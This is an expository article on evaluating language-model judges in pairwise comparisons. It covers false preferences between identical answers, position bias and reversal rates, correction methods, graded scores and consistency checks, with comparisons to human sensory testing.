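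The main test used 102 requests from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark that labels some answers to each request as better than others. There were 17 requests from each of six categories, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For each request, the judge compared two copies of a good answer and, separately, that answer with a worse one of similar length. Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.6-35B each judged the pairs with both the normal prompt and the strict one, which asked for a winner only if one answer was materially better.

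None of the four combinations of judge and prompt produced a false preference in 102 pairs of copies. The researchers then gave the same requests to two other judges. Qwen3.8 produced no false preferences with either prompt. The larger gpt-oss model (120 billion parameters) produced two with the normal prompt and none with the strict one.

These rates are far below those of human tasters, but the tasks differ. A taster has to compare two noisy impressions, while a language model receives both texts in full and may identify a copy by matching the words, without assessing quality.

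### How many copies a test needs

A judge that produces no false preferences in a test may still produce some later. If its true rate is *p* and the pairs are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 59 pairs the bound is 4.95%, so 59 is the fewest pairs that can show a rate below 5%. For 102 pairs it is 2.9%, and for 485 it is 0.6%. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of pairs.

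One false preference raises the number of pairs needed from 59 to 93, and two raise it to 124. gpt-oss did not pass with the normal prompt because it had two false preferences in 102 pairs. Its observed rate was 2.0%, but the upper bound was 6.0%. Usami and colleagues point out that this doesn't show its true rate is above 5%.

A test with only 59 pairs also fails many acceptable judges. A judge whose true rate of false preferences is 2% has only a 30% chance of giving none in 59 pairs. A researcher who expects occasional errors should therefore plan for more pairs from the start.

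The formula assumes that every pair has the same chance of producing a false preference and that the results are independent. Sending the same pair 59 times does not give independent results, especially at temperature zero, when the judge will usually repeat its verdict. In an earlier experiment by Usami and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie for all 40 pairs of identical answers that contained text, but chose a winner in all 40 comparisons of two empty answers and all 40 of two answers made only of spaces. Each set of 40 blank comparisons repeated a single prompt, so it provides little more evidence than one comparison.

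The blank pairs also show why a researcher should report results for each kind of input separately. The false-preference rate across all three sets is 67%, although the judge made no errors on ordinary text. The blank pairs matter only if the system using the judge can send it blank answers.

The test also needs a rule for invalid answers. Devstral Small 2 completed all 612 comparisons in the RewardBench 2 test, but wrapped 211 of its verdicts in formatting marks that the instructions did not allow. With the normal prompt, this affected 22 of the 102 pairs of copies. Usami and colleagues had set a 1% limit on invalid answers in advance, so they gave this judge no result. Dropping the invalid answers would have meant testing the judge only on cases where it followed instructions.

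### Why the judge must also find real differences

A judge that always answers "tie" never produces a false preference but is useless, so Usami and colleagues also required the judge to pick the better answer in unequal pairs. Ties, wrong choices and invalid answers all counted as failures. To pass, the judge needed a success rate whose lower 95% bound was at least 75%.

| Judge and prompt | False preferences between copies | Success on unequal pairs | Lower bound | Passes both tests |
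|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, normal | 0 of 102 | 82.4% | 77.9% | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 0 of 102 | 58.8% | 53.9% | No |
| Qwen3.6-35B, normal | 0 of 102 | 87.3% | 83.3% | Yes |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 0 of 102 | 79.4% | 74.5% | No |

There were already no false preferences for the strict prompt to reduce, and both judges failed with it. Qwen3.6-35B failed by only half a percentage point, which is weak evidence of whether it is useful in practice. Qwen2.5-32B's loss was much larger and came mostly from one order of presentation, in which its success fell from 87% to 46%. In the other order, its success fell from 78% to 72%.

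The strict prompt lowered success by different amounts for different judges. With Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss, success fell by only one to two and a half points and stayed well above the required level.

The 75% requirement reflects a judgement about how harmful wrong choices are compared with ties. A researcher might accept the strict prompt's extra ties if a wrong choice does much more harm than a tie, such as when a person reviews every tied pair. But a tie is close to a failure when the system must select an answer each time.

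A judge can also do well on average but poorly in one category. In a larger test, Usami and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-35B 485 previously unused requests from the same benchmark. It produced no false preferences between copies with either prompt, and it found the better answer in 86% of unequal comparisons with the normal prompt and 80% with the strict one. Both prompts passed both tests. But on requests that test whether an answer follows precise instructions, it found the better answer in only 59% of comparisons with the normal prompt and 38% with the strict one. The overall pass is therefore weak evidence that this judge is suitable for training a model to follow instructions.

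### Equal items that are not copies

Most ties that matter in practice involve two different answers of similar quality. The equally good but differently worded answers that Usami and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B came from the same early experiment as the blank ones. Three judges compared 60 such pairs in both orders, and a checklist for each of ten tasks defined what made the answers equal. All three judges had tied every pair of copies that contained text, but their results on the reworded pairs were very different:

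| Judge | Winner chosen between copies | Winner chosen between reworded answers | Pairs where the same answer won twice | Pairs where the same position won twice | Pairs with a winner in only one order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 of 40 | 120 of 120 | 2 | 58 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0 of 40 | 119 of 120 | 27 | 32 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 40 | 31 of 120 | 0 | 5 | 21 |

Llama-3.1-8B never preferred one copy to another, but it chose a winner every time the wording differed, nearly always by position. Testing it only on copies would have missed this. Qwen2.5-14B's choices are harder to interpret because it chose the same answer in both orders in 27 pairs, and it may have been responding to a difference in style that the checklist did not cover. Calling those choices false assumes that nothing outside the checklist matters.

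Computer code offers a stricter definition of equality. Usami and colleagues built 96 programming tasks, each with two correct programs written differently and one faulty program. They ran the programs on every input in a limited range, nearly 52,000 in total, and confirmed that the two correct programs always gave the same output. Three judges (Qwen3.8, gpt-oss and Nemotron 3 Super) then compared the programs under both a normal and a strict prompt.

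Every judge rated all 96 pairs of copies and all 96 pairs of equivalent programs as ties, in both orders and with both prompts. They also passed the test on unequal pairs, where Qwen3.8 picked the correct program over the faulty one in at least 95% of comparisons and gpt-oss did so every time. Judges can therefore treat different programs as equal and still find real faults.

However, the question in this experiment was unusually clear. The researchers told the judges to compare correctness and ignore style, length and efficiency, whereas a request for the "better" essay leaves much more room for preference. Many of the 96 tasks were also similar, because the researchers made them from eight templates with 12 settings each. Zero failures would give an upper bound of 3.1% on the failure rate if all 96 tasks were independent, but 31% if the 12 versions of each template always produced the same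 result, because the test would then contain only eight independent tasks.

Even on these programs, a judge's ties could depend on what else was in the prompt. For 32 of the tasks, Usami and colleagues added a third program and told the judge to compare only the original two. When the original two were equivalent, the third was faulty. With the normal prompt, Qwen3.8's rate of correct ties fell from 100% to 86%, because it chose a winner in nine of 64 comparisons. With the strict prompt, it chose a winner in two. When one of the original programs was faulty, the third was correct, and Qwen3.8's success rate rose from 92% to 98% with either prompt. The extra program may have helped it recognise the fault. gpt-oss's answers did not change in either case. Researchers who plan to show a judge a reference answer should therefore include the same kind of reference when testing the judge on equal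 pairs.

### Identical options without a tie

Some experiments force the judge to choose, so it cannot say that two identical items are equal. The best it can do is pick each copy half the time. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models this way. Each model saw two investment portfolios, described by expected return and risk, and had to answer with one letter. In 170 of the pairs, both portfolios were the same.

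Their reflexivity index compares the probabilities of the two letters:

R = 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B))

The score ranges from 0, when a model always chooses the same letter, to 1, when it splits its choices evenly. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average, 0.84, which corresponds to a split of about 58% to 42%. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.80 and Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.27. The other nine models scored below 0.1, including GPT-4o at 0.009 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.000.

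These scores are compatible with Usami and colleagues' tests, in which judges that could answer "tie" showed almost no false preferences. A model may recognise that two portfolios are identical and still always answer "A" when it has to choose.

A model that picks letters at random scores a perfect 1, so a high score can be as uninformative as a judge that always answers "tie". This partly explains Llama-3.1-8B's score, since it responded least of the twelve models to differences between portfolios. In Buchanan and Foster's fitted model, one unit of value changed its log-odds by 0.04, compared with 1.48 for Gemma 4 31B, which scored 0.000 on reflexivity. The index measures how far the choice departs from an even split, so a model that answers everything more decisively will usually score lower.

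The scores also changed with the wording. Ministral 3 8B rose from 0.09 to 0.72 when the prompt presented the same portfolios more compactly, and Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.80 to 0.17 when the instructions were reworded. Training also had a large effect. Buchanan and Foster trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B to follow particular attitudes to risk, with a penalty for favouring either of two identical portfolios. After training, both versions scored about 0.99, at least on portfolio questions like those in the training.

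Buchanan and Foster argue that a preference between identical portfolios has no economic consequence, because the investor gets the same portfolio either way. Their other results show that the tendency to choose by position can matter when the options differ. They showed seven of the models pairs of different portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position both times. This happened in none of the 1,260 pairs where one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, in 14% of pairs where the higher return came with more risk, and in 42% of pairs that were about equal in value according to the models' own estimated preferences.

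## Controlling for order, memory and attention

The order in which items are presented affects people's comparisons, and psychologists have studied why for more than a century. Some of the reasons involve memory and don't apply to a language model, but order still changes many of a model's judgements.

### Comparing through memory

A taster cannot taste two soups at once, so they compare the second with a memory of the first. Wichchukit and O'Mahony list forgetting and contrast between samples among the things that affect a taster's sensitivity. The first sample can also leave a taste behind. According to *Novel Modelling Approaches to Characterize and Quantify Carryover Effects on Sensory Acceptability*, earlier samples affected how greasy, tender and juicy people found restructured steaks, while studies of beverages found no such carry-over.

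Order can bias a taster towards the first sample, whatever it is, and can also make the taster less sensitive to differences. Testing both orders can balance out the bias, but it doesn't restore the lost sensitivity.

One account of the loss is the internal reference model, tested by Kelber, Ulrich and colleagues (2026), in *Internal reference updating in visual duration discrimination*. In this model, people compare the second item with a reference that blends the first item with items from earlier trials:

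reference = g × previous reference + (1 − g) × impression of the first item

The weight g is at least 0 and less than 1. At g = 0, earlier trials have no influence and only the difference between the two impressions matters, as in the simple d′ calculations.

Suppose someone must say which of two flashes of light lasts longer, and g, the weight given to the previous reference, is 0.3. One flash always lasts 500 milliseconds and the other varies around that length, so the previous reference is about 500. If the fixed flash comes first, the reference stays at 500, and a 560-millisecond second flash differs from it by 60. If the 560-millisecond flash comes first, the reference becomes 0.3 × 500 + 0.7 × 560 = 542, and the fixed flash differs from it by only 42. The noise is the same in both orders, so the person is more likely to miss the difference when the varying flash comes first.

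Kelber and colleagues ran four experiments with 40 people each. Each person judged 720 times which of two intervals, marked by a red light, was longer. The fixed interval was 80 milliseconds in one half of the session and 500 in the other. The experiments varied the pause between the intervals and whether the light marked them by going on or off. In all eight conditions, people told the intervals apart better when the fixed one came first. The effect was weaker with a shorter pause, which may leave less time for the first impression to blend into the reference.

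The same pattern appears with other kinds of items. *Order effects in stimulus discrimination challenge established models of comparative judgement* (Ellinghaus, Bausenhart and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of earlier experiments. The average effect was 0.61 standard deviations for durations and 0.86 for other attributes, such as brightness and loudness. For very short durations it was 0.23, which could be due to chance. A few experiments with short durations found the opposite effect, which the internal reference model cannot produce. A rival theory, the sensation weighting model, can produce both effects because it gives each item its own weight. Kelber and colleagues suspect that the opposite results came from the way those experiments estimated sensitivity.

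Blending can also bias the answers. If the previous reference is 500 milliseconds and flashes of 400 and 420 milliseconds follow, the new reference is 430, so the person wrongly judges the first flash to be longer. With two long flashes, the error favours the second. Psychologists call this contraction bias, and Ashourian and Loewenstein (2011), in *Bayesian Inference Underlies the Contraction Bias in Delayed Comparison Tasks*, explain it as a way of using past experience to compensate for a noisy memory. A fixed adjustment in favour of the second item would not correct the bias, because its direction depends on the items.

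Order affects preferences as well. Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues, in *Order in Choice Effects of Serial Position on Preferences*, gave people two to five wines one at a time and found that the first wine had a large advantage. People who knew a lot about wine also tended to favour later wines in the longer sequences. Memory cannot fully explain position effects, because they also occur when people can see every option at once. According to *Position Effects in Choice From Simultaneous Displays*, the best position is first on a ballot but in the middle on a supermarket shelf.

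### What differs for a language model

Both answers stay in a language model's context (the text it can use for its reply) until it gives a verdict. Nothing carries over from earlier comparisons unless they are also in the context.

The two positions are still not equivalent. Most language models process text from beginning to end, so their internal representation of the second answer can depend on the first, but not the other way round. This may contribute to order effects, but it doesn't by itself predict which position a model will favour.

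Order also matters when language models judge legal disputes. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), models read arguments from both sides and chose a winner. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. Eight models significantly favoured one position, but order also changed outcomes for models without a significant preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first party in 44% of trials, which was not significantly different from half, yet its winner changed in 18% of trials when the order was reversed. Some of those changes could be random variation between runs.

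Asking for several comparisons in one conversation adds another problem because the model can see its earlier answers. Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, asked eight models, now several generations old, to rate how similar two countries were. People tend to give a higher rating when the less prominent country comes first. Only nine of the 96 combinations of model, temperature and wording showed this effect and lost it when both orders appeared in one prompt. GPT-4 and two Llama 3 models always gave identical ratings when shown both orders together. But a model can do this by copying its first rating, so a test of order effects should use a separate conversation for each order.

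A researcher who needs to keep many comparisons in one conversation can test for carry-over by placing the same pair after different earlier pairs. If a mediocre answer wins more often after poor answers than after excellent ones, the earlier comparisons are affecting the verdict.

Swapping is not enough to control for order when a prompt has more than two candidates. Five candidates, for example, have 120 possible orders. A researcher can put each candidate in every position once with only five prompts, by moving the first candidate to the end each time. But each candidate then always follows the same neighbour, except when it comes first. Random orders avoid this but need more prompts to balance the positions.

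Other candidates can also affect a verdict through their content, as the third program did in Usami and colleagues' test. Extra items can improve people's performance. In *Retrieval tasks differentially influence memory for object features*, Archer and Persaud (2026) showed people two examples of each kind of object, such as a full mug and an empty one. Later, people chose between each original picture and a version in the other state. They were right 79% of the time when they made both choices on one screen and 72% when they made them separately. Presenting the choices together gave no such advantage when both examples had originally appeared in the same state.

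### How often order changes the verdict

Researchers measure position effects in two main ways. Net position bias is how far the first position's share of wins is from one half. The reversal rate is the share of pairs in which the winner changes when the items swap places. Suppose a judge always picks the first answer to mathematics questions and the second answer to history questions. With equal numbers of each type of question, its net bias is zero but its reversal rate is 100%.

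In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers, collecting about 541,000 judgements at temperature zero. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons with human ratings, net position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. A bias of 0.192 corresponds to a split of about 69% to 31% between the positions. Newer and larger models were generally less biased, with exceptions such as GPT-5.4, which had a bias of 0.083 compared with 0.013 for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

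Sixteen of the judges were also tested for reversals. Their median reversal rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, which has harder questions with objectively correct answers. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% to 38%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed less often on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so the models might behave differently with it on.

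Length had almost no effect in this study. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, although the researchers tested this with only one prompt format.

Repeating a comparison in the same order does not reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the highest bias of the 21 judges, but its agreement with itself over repeated runs was 0.992, where 1 is perfect. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested both repetition and swapping on four small open models. Repeating 100 comparisons in the same order changed none of the verdicts, while swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47, depending on the judge. In a larger set of 534 pairs, the judges' original verdicts were correct in 60% to 69% of the pairs where swapping did not reverse the verdict, but in only 47% to 51% of the pairs where it did, which is close to guessing.

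Apparent position bias can have other causes. GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict favoured answer A on 21 of Yagubyan's 29 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's did on 17. Yagubyan calls this a first-position bias. But GPT-4o-mini also wrote the A answers, so a preference for its own writing could explain part of its result.

Position bias can change individual verdicts without changing the overall result. Ayyagari swapped the positions of two Gemini models of clearly different quality, and the same model won overall in all ten runs with both judges. The effect could be larger for models of similar quality.

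The measured reversal rate also depends on how a researcher reads the verdict. Some systems take whichever of the two permitted labels the judge is more likely to write first, without waiting for it to write an answer. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) compared this shortcut with written verdicts. On one benchmark, three Qwen3 models would have started with something other than a label for 12% to 49% of pairs. On 924 such pairs, the reversal rate was 89.7% with the shortcut and 47.5% with written verdicts. In 827 of its 829 reversals, the shortcut picked the answer shown first in both orders. It changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in seven of ten conditions, so checking only accuracy would usually have missed the problem.

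### Why noise cannot push reversals above half

Random variation in verdicts can produce reversals without any position bias, but only up to a limit. Suppose a judge picks A with probability *p* each time, whatever the order, and its two verdicts are independent. The winner changes if the judge picks A and then B, or B and then A. Each of these has probability p(1 − p), so

P(reversal) = 2p(1 − p) = ½ − 2(p − ½)²

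The squared term is never negative, so the reversal rate cannot exceed 50%, and it reaches 50% only when p = ½. At p = 0.7 it is 42%, and at p = 0.9 it is 18%. A mixture of easy and hard pairs has the same limit, because its reversal rate is an average of rates that are each at most 50%.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found a rate above this limit. Judges from four families of open models compared answers to 194 requests in both orders, giving 9,312 judgements in all. Overall, 55.4% of pairs reversed:

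| Judge family | Reversal rate |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 78.8% |
| Yi 1.5 | 53.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 47.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 42.1% |

Independent noise cannot explain Gemma's rate. Yi's rate is only just above the limit, given that the margin of error with 1,164 pairs per judge is about three percentage points even if the pairs are independent. The rates for Llama and Qwen could come from noise, position bias or both.

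When the same answer wins in both orders, each position gets one win, so only reversed pairs can give one position more wins than the other. If the answer shown first had won both times in every reversed pair, the first position's share of wins would have been 50% + 55.4%/2, or 77.7%. The actual share was 77.8%, so nearly all the reversals must have favoured the first position, whereas independent noise would have favoured each position about equally often.

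A judge that ignored the content and picked the first answer with probability *q* would have a different reversal rate. Its winner changes whenever it picks the same position twice, so

P(reversal) = q² + (1 − q)²

Gemma's reversal rate of 78.8% gives a *q* of about 88%. A judge that always ignored content could produce the same rate, though Awuni and colleagues do not claim that Gemma does this.

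### Separating content from position

Suppose a judge picks A 90% of the time when A comes first and 40% of the time when A comes second. It reverses its choice between the two orders 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time, more than independent noise alone could produce. The judge leans towards the first answer, but A also wins more often than B overall.

The simplest correction is to average A's win rates in the two orders, which gives 65%. A would win this often if a coin flip decided the order each time. Averaging requires no assumption about how position affects the judge, but it does not estimate how often A would win without position bias.

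A second method separates the effects of content and position on the log-odds scale used by the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that coming first adds a fixed amount, *b*, to an answer's log-odds of winning, while A's advantage in content, *s*, stays the same:

log-odds of A when first = s + b = ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20

log-odds of A when second = s − b = ln(0.4 / 0.6) = −0.41

Half the sum gives s = 0.90, and half the difference gives b = 1.30. Without the position effect, A's probability of winning would be 1 / (1 + e^(−0.90)), or about 71%.

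The corrected figure changes under other assumptions about how position affects the judge. If position shifts an impression that varies along a bell curve, as in signal detection theory, the figure is about 70%. Alternatively, the judge may sometimes pick the first answer regardless of content and otherwise judge normally. To match the observed rates, it would have to ignore content in half of calls, with A winning 80% of the normal judgements. A would then win 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90% of calls when shown first and 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% when shown second. All three explanations fit the two observed rates exactly, so those rates alone cannot distinguish between them.

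All these methods show that the judge favours A, but they give different estimates of how strongly. The difference matters when a researcher uses the result as a measure of strength or a training reward. Sampling error also adds uncertainty. With 50 calls in each order, the 95% interval for the log-odds estimate of 71% would run from about 59% to 81%.

The log-odds method also requires a probability for each order, because a single verdict gives a rate of 0% or 100%, which makes the log-odds infinite. A researcher can repeat the calls or estimate one position effect from many pairs. The second option requires fewer calls, but it assumes that position has the same effect on every pair, which would be wrong for a judge that favours the first answer on some topics and the second on others. Reading the label probabilities directly also saves calls, but Villuri and colleagues' results show that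 it can greatly exaggerate the effect of position.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Extra cost | What it leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | None | Position bias in each individual verdict |
| Both orders, averaged | Twice the calls | Preferences that position bias makes look weaker |
| Both orders, reversals counted as ties | Twice the calls | Real preferences hidden by the ties |
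| Fresh conversation for each comparison | Repeating the instructions | Position bias within the pair |
| Written reasoning | Longer answers | Reversals that remain after reasoning |

Showing the two responses in random order is often enough for comparing two models over hundreds of requests, because neither model benefits from position on average. With 1,000 calls, a researcher can have the judge compare responses to 1,000 requests once each in random order, or to 500 requests in both orders. Using both orders covers half as many requests but shows which verdicts depend on order.

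Counting reversals as ties prevents position from determining the winner, but it makes many pairs look equal when they are not. In the example, A wins in both orders in 36% of pairs, B wins in both orders in 6%, and the remaining 58% become ties. Counting each tie as half a win for A gives 65%, the same as the plain average. Dropping the ties gives A 86% of the wins, which overstates the preference because an answer has to win twice to count. Under the log-odds assumptions, dropping the ties exactly doubles the estimate of A's content advantage, from 0.90 to 1.79.

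Awuni and colleagues measured whether judges favour models from their own family, and the result depended heavily on how they treated reversals. When they counted each reversal as half a win for both sides, support for models from the judge's own family was 6.7 percentage points higher than for other models. When they kept only pairs without reversals, the gap rose to 21.1 points. They warn against treating the larger figure as a corrected estimate, partly because more of the remaining pairs came from the steadier judges, such as Qwen.

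Averaging over both orders also fails when position overwhelms content. If a judge always picks the first answer, each answer in a pair wins 50% of the time, even when one is excellent and the other is nonsense.

Asking models to reason in writing before they judge has had mixed effects on order bias. When Liu and colleagues tested this on summary comparisons in 2024, Llama-3-8B kept the same winner after the summaries were swapped in 65% of pairs, down from 76% without reasoning. For Deepseek-chat-v2, the rate rose from 73% to 76%. In the newer legal study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning changed its winner in 18% of trials. Researchers should therefore measure the reversal rate with reasoning switched on rather than assume that reasoning prevents reversals.

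Evaluators may eventually be able to swap the order of only those pairs whose verdicts are most likely to reverse. Shaik and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict reversals from a model's internal activations just before its first verdict. The classifier's area under the ROC curve was between 0.62 and 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing. The method requires access to the model's internals, and the researchers did not test how many model calls it would save.

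### Asking which item is worse

Liu and colleagues also reversed the question, since a judge that rates A better than B should also rate B worse than A. On the summaries, without written reasoning, Deepseek-chat-v2 passed this test in 85% of comparisons and Llama-3-8B in only 49%, although Llama-3-8B was the better of the two when the summaries swapped places. The two checks can therefore detect different faults.

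Using both questions in both orders helps to identify the fault:

| Judge | Better? A first | Better? B first | Worse? A first | Worse? B first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently prefers A | A | A | B | B |
| Always picks the first item | A | B | A | B |
| Prefers A but reads "worse" as "better" | A | A | A | A |

The third judge passes the swap check, because it picks A whatever the order. Only the reversed question exposes its mistake.

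The reversed question can also separate content from position when the order is fixed, as when a judge compares the opening and closing speeches of a debate. Suppose the judge names the first speech, A, as better 90% of the time and as worse 60% of the time. The log-odds are 2.20 and 0.41. If position affects both answers equally, subtracting the second figure from the first removes its effect. Half the difference is again 0.90, which corresponds to a 71% preference for A based on content. This assumes that the judge treats "worse" as the exact opposite of "better". A judge that looks for strengths when asked which speech is better, and for mistakes when asked which is worse, might name the same ambitious but flawed speech both times without any position bias.

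## Using ties, strengths and scores

A winner alone does not show how far apart two items are. A researcher who needs the size of the gap can ask the judge for a graded answer or calculate a number from the judge's behaviour. The common methods measure different things:

| Graded answer | What it measures | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Labels such as "slightly better" | Which of a few ranges the gap falls into | Where the judge draws the line between labels |
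| Separate scores, subtracted | The distance between two positions on a numbered scale | The judge may use only a few of the numbers |
| Answer-token probability | How strongly the model leans towards one answer as it starts to write it | The answer format, and reasoning the model has not yet written |
| Repeated calls | How often the judge picks each item | Too few calls |
| Amounts of money | The price change that would cancel out the gap | Budgets |

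### What each number measures

A judge given one prompt from *From Weights to Words* (2026) must say which of two options has more of some quality, "and by how much". If the judge replies with a label, it needs a threshold for each label. Suppose A is one unit stronger than B, in units of the judge's own variability. The judge says "slightly better" when the gap between its two impressions exceeds 0.5, and "much better" when it exceeds 2. It will then call A slightly better 40% of the time and much better 24% of the time, declare a tie 22% of the time, and favour B 14% of the time. A single "much better" is therefore weak evidence of a large difference in strength.

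Scoring answers separately can hide small differences that an AI judge detects when it compares the answers directly. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, asked GPT-5 to score answers from 0 to 100, and it used only about 20 different values. On 7,000 pairs of answers, the scores tied 59.8% of the time. When GPT-5 compared the same pairs directly, it declared a tie in only 3.9%. In 3,662 of the pairs with equal scores, a reference score favoured one answer. The direct comparison picked a winner in nearly all of these, and it agreed with the reference score 78.5% of the time. Nearly equal scores, like those in Yagubyan's experiment, can also hide differences that the judge is able to detect.

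Token probabilities and repeated calls both measure how reliably a judge chooses A. A reliable choice can rest on a trivial difference, as with the two essays that differed in one spelling mistake, but confidence often rises with the size of the difference. GPT-5's direct comparisons were right 66% of the time when the reference scores were close and 94% when they were far apart. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), two of the researchers labelled 204 comparisons without seeing the judge's output. They agreed with each other on 55% of the comparisons where the judge was least confident and 82% of those where it was most confident, so the judge's probability tracked how clear the choice was to these two people. But in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), which tested judges on search results, confidence was almost the same for right and wrong verdicts.

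A judge can also state a probability in words. Landesberg compared how closely GPT-5's stated probabilities and token probabilities matched how often it was right. For example, it should be right 70% of the time when it gives 70%. The average error was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities.

Money gives very different items a common unit. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), five people stated how much they would pay to get the better of two chatbot answers, across more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on these amounts had a 56% smaller mean squared error than one trained only on which answer people chose. The labellers said naming an amount took about 6% to 10% longer per pair.

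### Differences must add up

Unlike plain rankings, graded answers must also be consistent in the size of the differences they give. If A leads B by 2 and B leads C by 1, then A must lead C by 3. In general, the differences along any path between two items must add up to the direct difference between them.

Suppose a judge reports that A beats B by 2, B beats C by 1, and A beats C by 1. These answers consistently rank A first, B second and C third, but the margins conflict. The first two margins add up to a lead of 3 for A over C, while the direct comparison gives 1, so no set of scores can reproduce all three answers.

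A researcher can still look for the scores that come closest. The least-squares method picks the scores that minimise the sum of the squared errors:

(s_A − s_B − 2)² + (s_B − s_C − 1)² + (s_A − s_C − 1)²

The two routes disagree by 2, and the best fit spreads this disagreement equally over the three comparisons. It lowers the first two leads by 2/3 each and raises the third by 2/3:

| Comparison | Judge's answer | Best fit |
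|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 4/3 |
| B over C | 1 | 1/3 |
| A over C | 1 | 5/3 |

The fitted scores are 1 for A, −1/3 for B and −2/3 for C. They put A ahead of B by 4/3 and B ahead of C by 1/3, which add up to A's lead of 5/3 over C. The squared errors total 4/3 and the squares of the original answers total 6, so the scores leave 22% of the original sum of squares unexplained.

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) introduced HodgeRank, which extends this calculation to any number of items, even when some pairs have not been compared. It gives more weight to pairs with more comparisons. Jiang and colleagues treat the part of the answers that the scores don't explain as a "certificate of reliability" for the scores, because if that part is large, no set of scores represents the answers well.

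HodgeRank also divides the remainder into two parts. The first, called curl, comes from groups of three items whose differences don't add up, like A, B and C above. The second, called the harmonic part, comes from longer loops. For example, six items might form a ring, each compared only with its two neighbours and each beating the next by 1. No three of them have all been compared with one another, so checking triples finds no inconsistency, but the differences around the ring add up to 6 instead of 0. If a judge has compared every pair, there is no harmonic part, and checking every triple is enough to find any inconsistency.

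Jiang and colleagues illustrate curl with food. People may disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and about how to rank caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all of them prefer the second group to the first. Most of the inconsistency is local, so the broad ranking is reliable even though the order within each group is not.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes curl as the source of cycles in pairwise judgements. With graded answers, however, curl can appear without a cycle, as in the worked case.

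Some formats fail the addition test even when the judge is consistent. If "much better" counts as 2 and is the strongest label available, a judge that finds A much better than B and B much better than C cannot report a lead of 4 for A over C. Percentages also fail to add. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a judge prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, it should prefer A to C 88% of the time. The first two margins are 46 percentage points each, but the third is only 76. The corresponding log-odds are about 1, 1 and 2, so they do add. A researcher should therefore convert choice rates to log-odds before testing them.

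### Six models put prices on flights, apartments and hotels

Amounts of money have no upper limit of this kind, so they allow a more direct test. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a short description of what a person wanted and then asked for dollar amounts. They used three descriptions each for flights, apartments and hotels. One description of a traveller began, "Keeping the fare low is my main priority."

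The models answered two types of question. An item question asked for the most the person would pay for one item, with no price shown. A pair question showed two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the person to find the two offers equally good. A positive answer meant the second offer was better, because it could cost more and still match the first. Each model answered each of 300 questions 15 times, always in a separate prompt, and the researchers averaged the 15 answers.

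The path test compared a model's direct answer about two offers with the sum of its answers for two steps through an intermediate offer. Suppose the direct answer is that a slow flight must become $90 cheaper to match a fast one. If the two steps through a medium-length flight are $60 each, the path total is $120, and the two results differ by $30.

The second test compared pair answers with item answers. Suppose a model estimates that a person would pay at most $400 for a flight listed at $300, and at most $500 for another listed at $360. The first flight is then a bargain by $100 and the second by $140, so the pair answer should be $40 in favour of the second flight. An answer of $10 would be inconsistent but keep the same preference, while −$20 would reverse it.

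Ford and colleagues also fitted one dollar value per item to all the answers about a given description and measured the typical error that remained. The table gives this error as a percentage of the average listed price. A comparison failed a test when the 95% confidence interval for the disagreement excluded zero.

| Model | Error, flights | Error, apartments | Error, hotels | Failed path test | Failed pair-against-item test | Clear reversals, pair against item |
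|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 66 of 96 | 41 of 48 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 51 of 96 | 37 of 48 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 37 of 96 | 40 of 48 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 38 of 96 | 31 of 48 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 53 of 96 | 42 of 48 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 6 of 96 | 20 of 48 | 1 |

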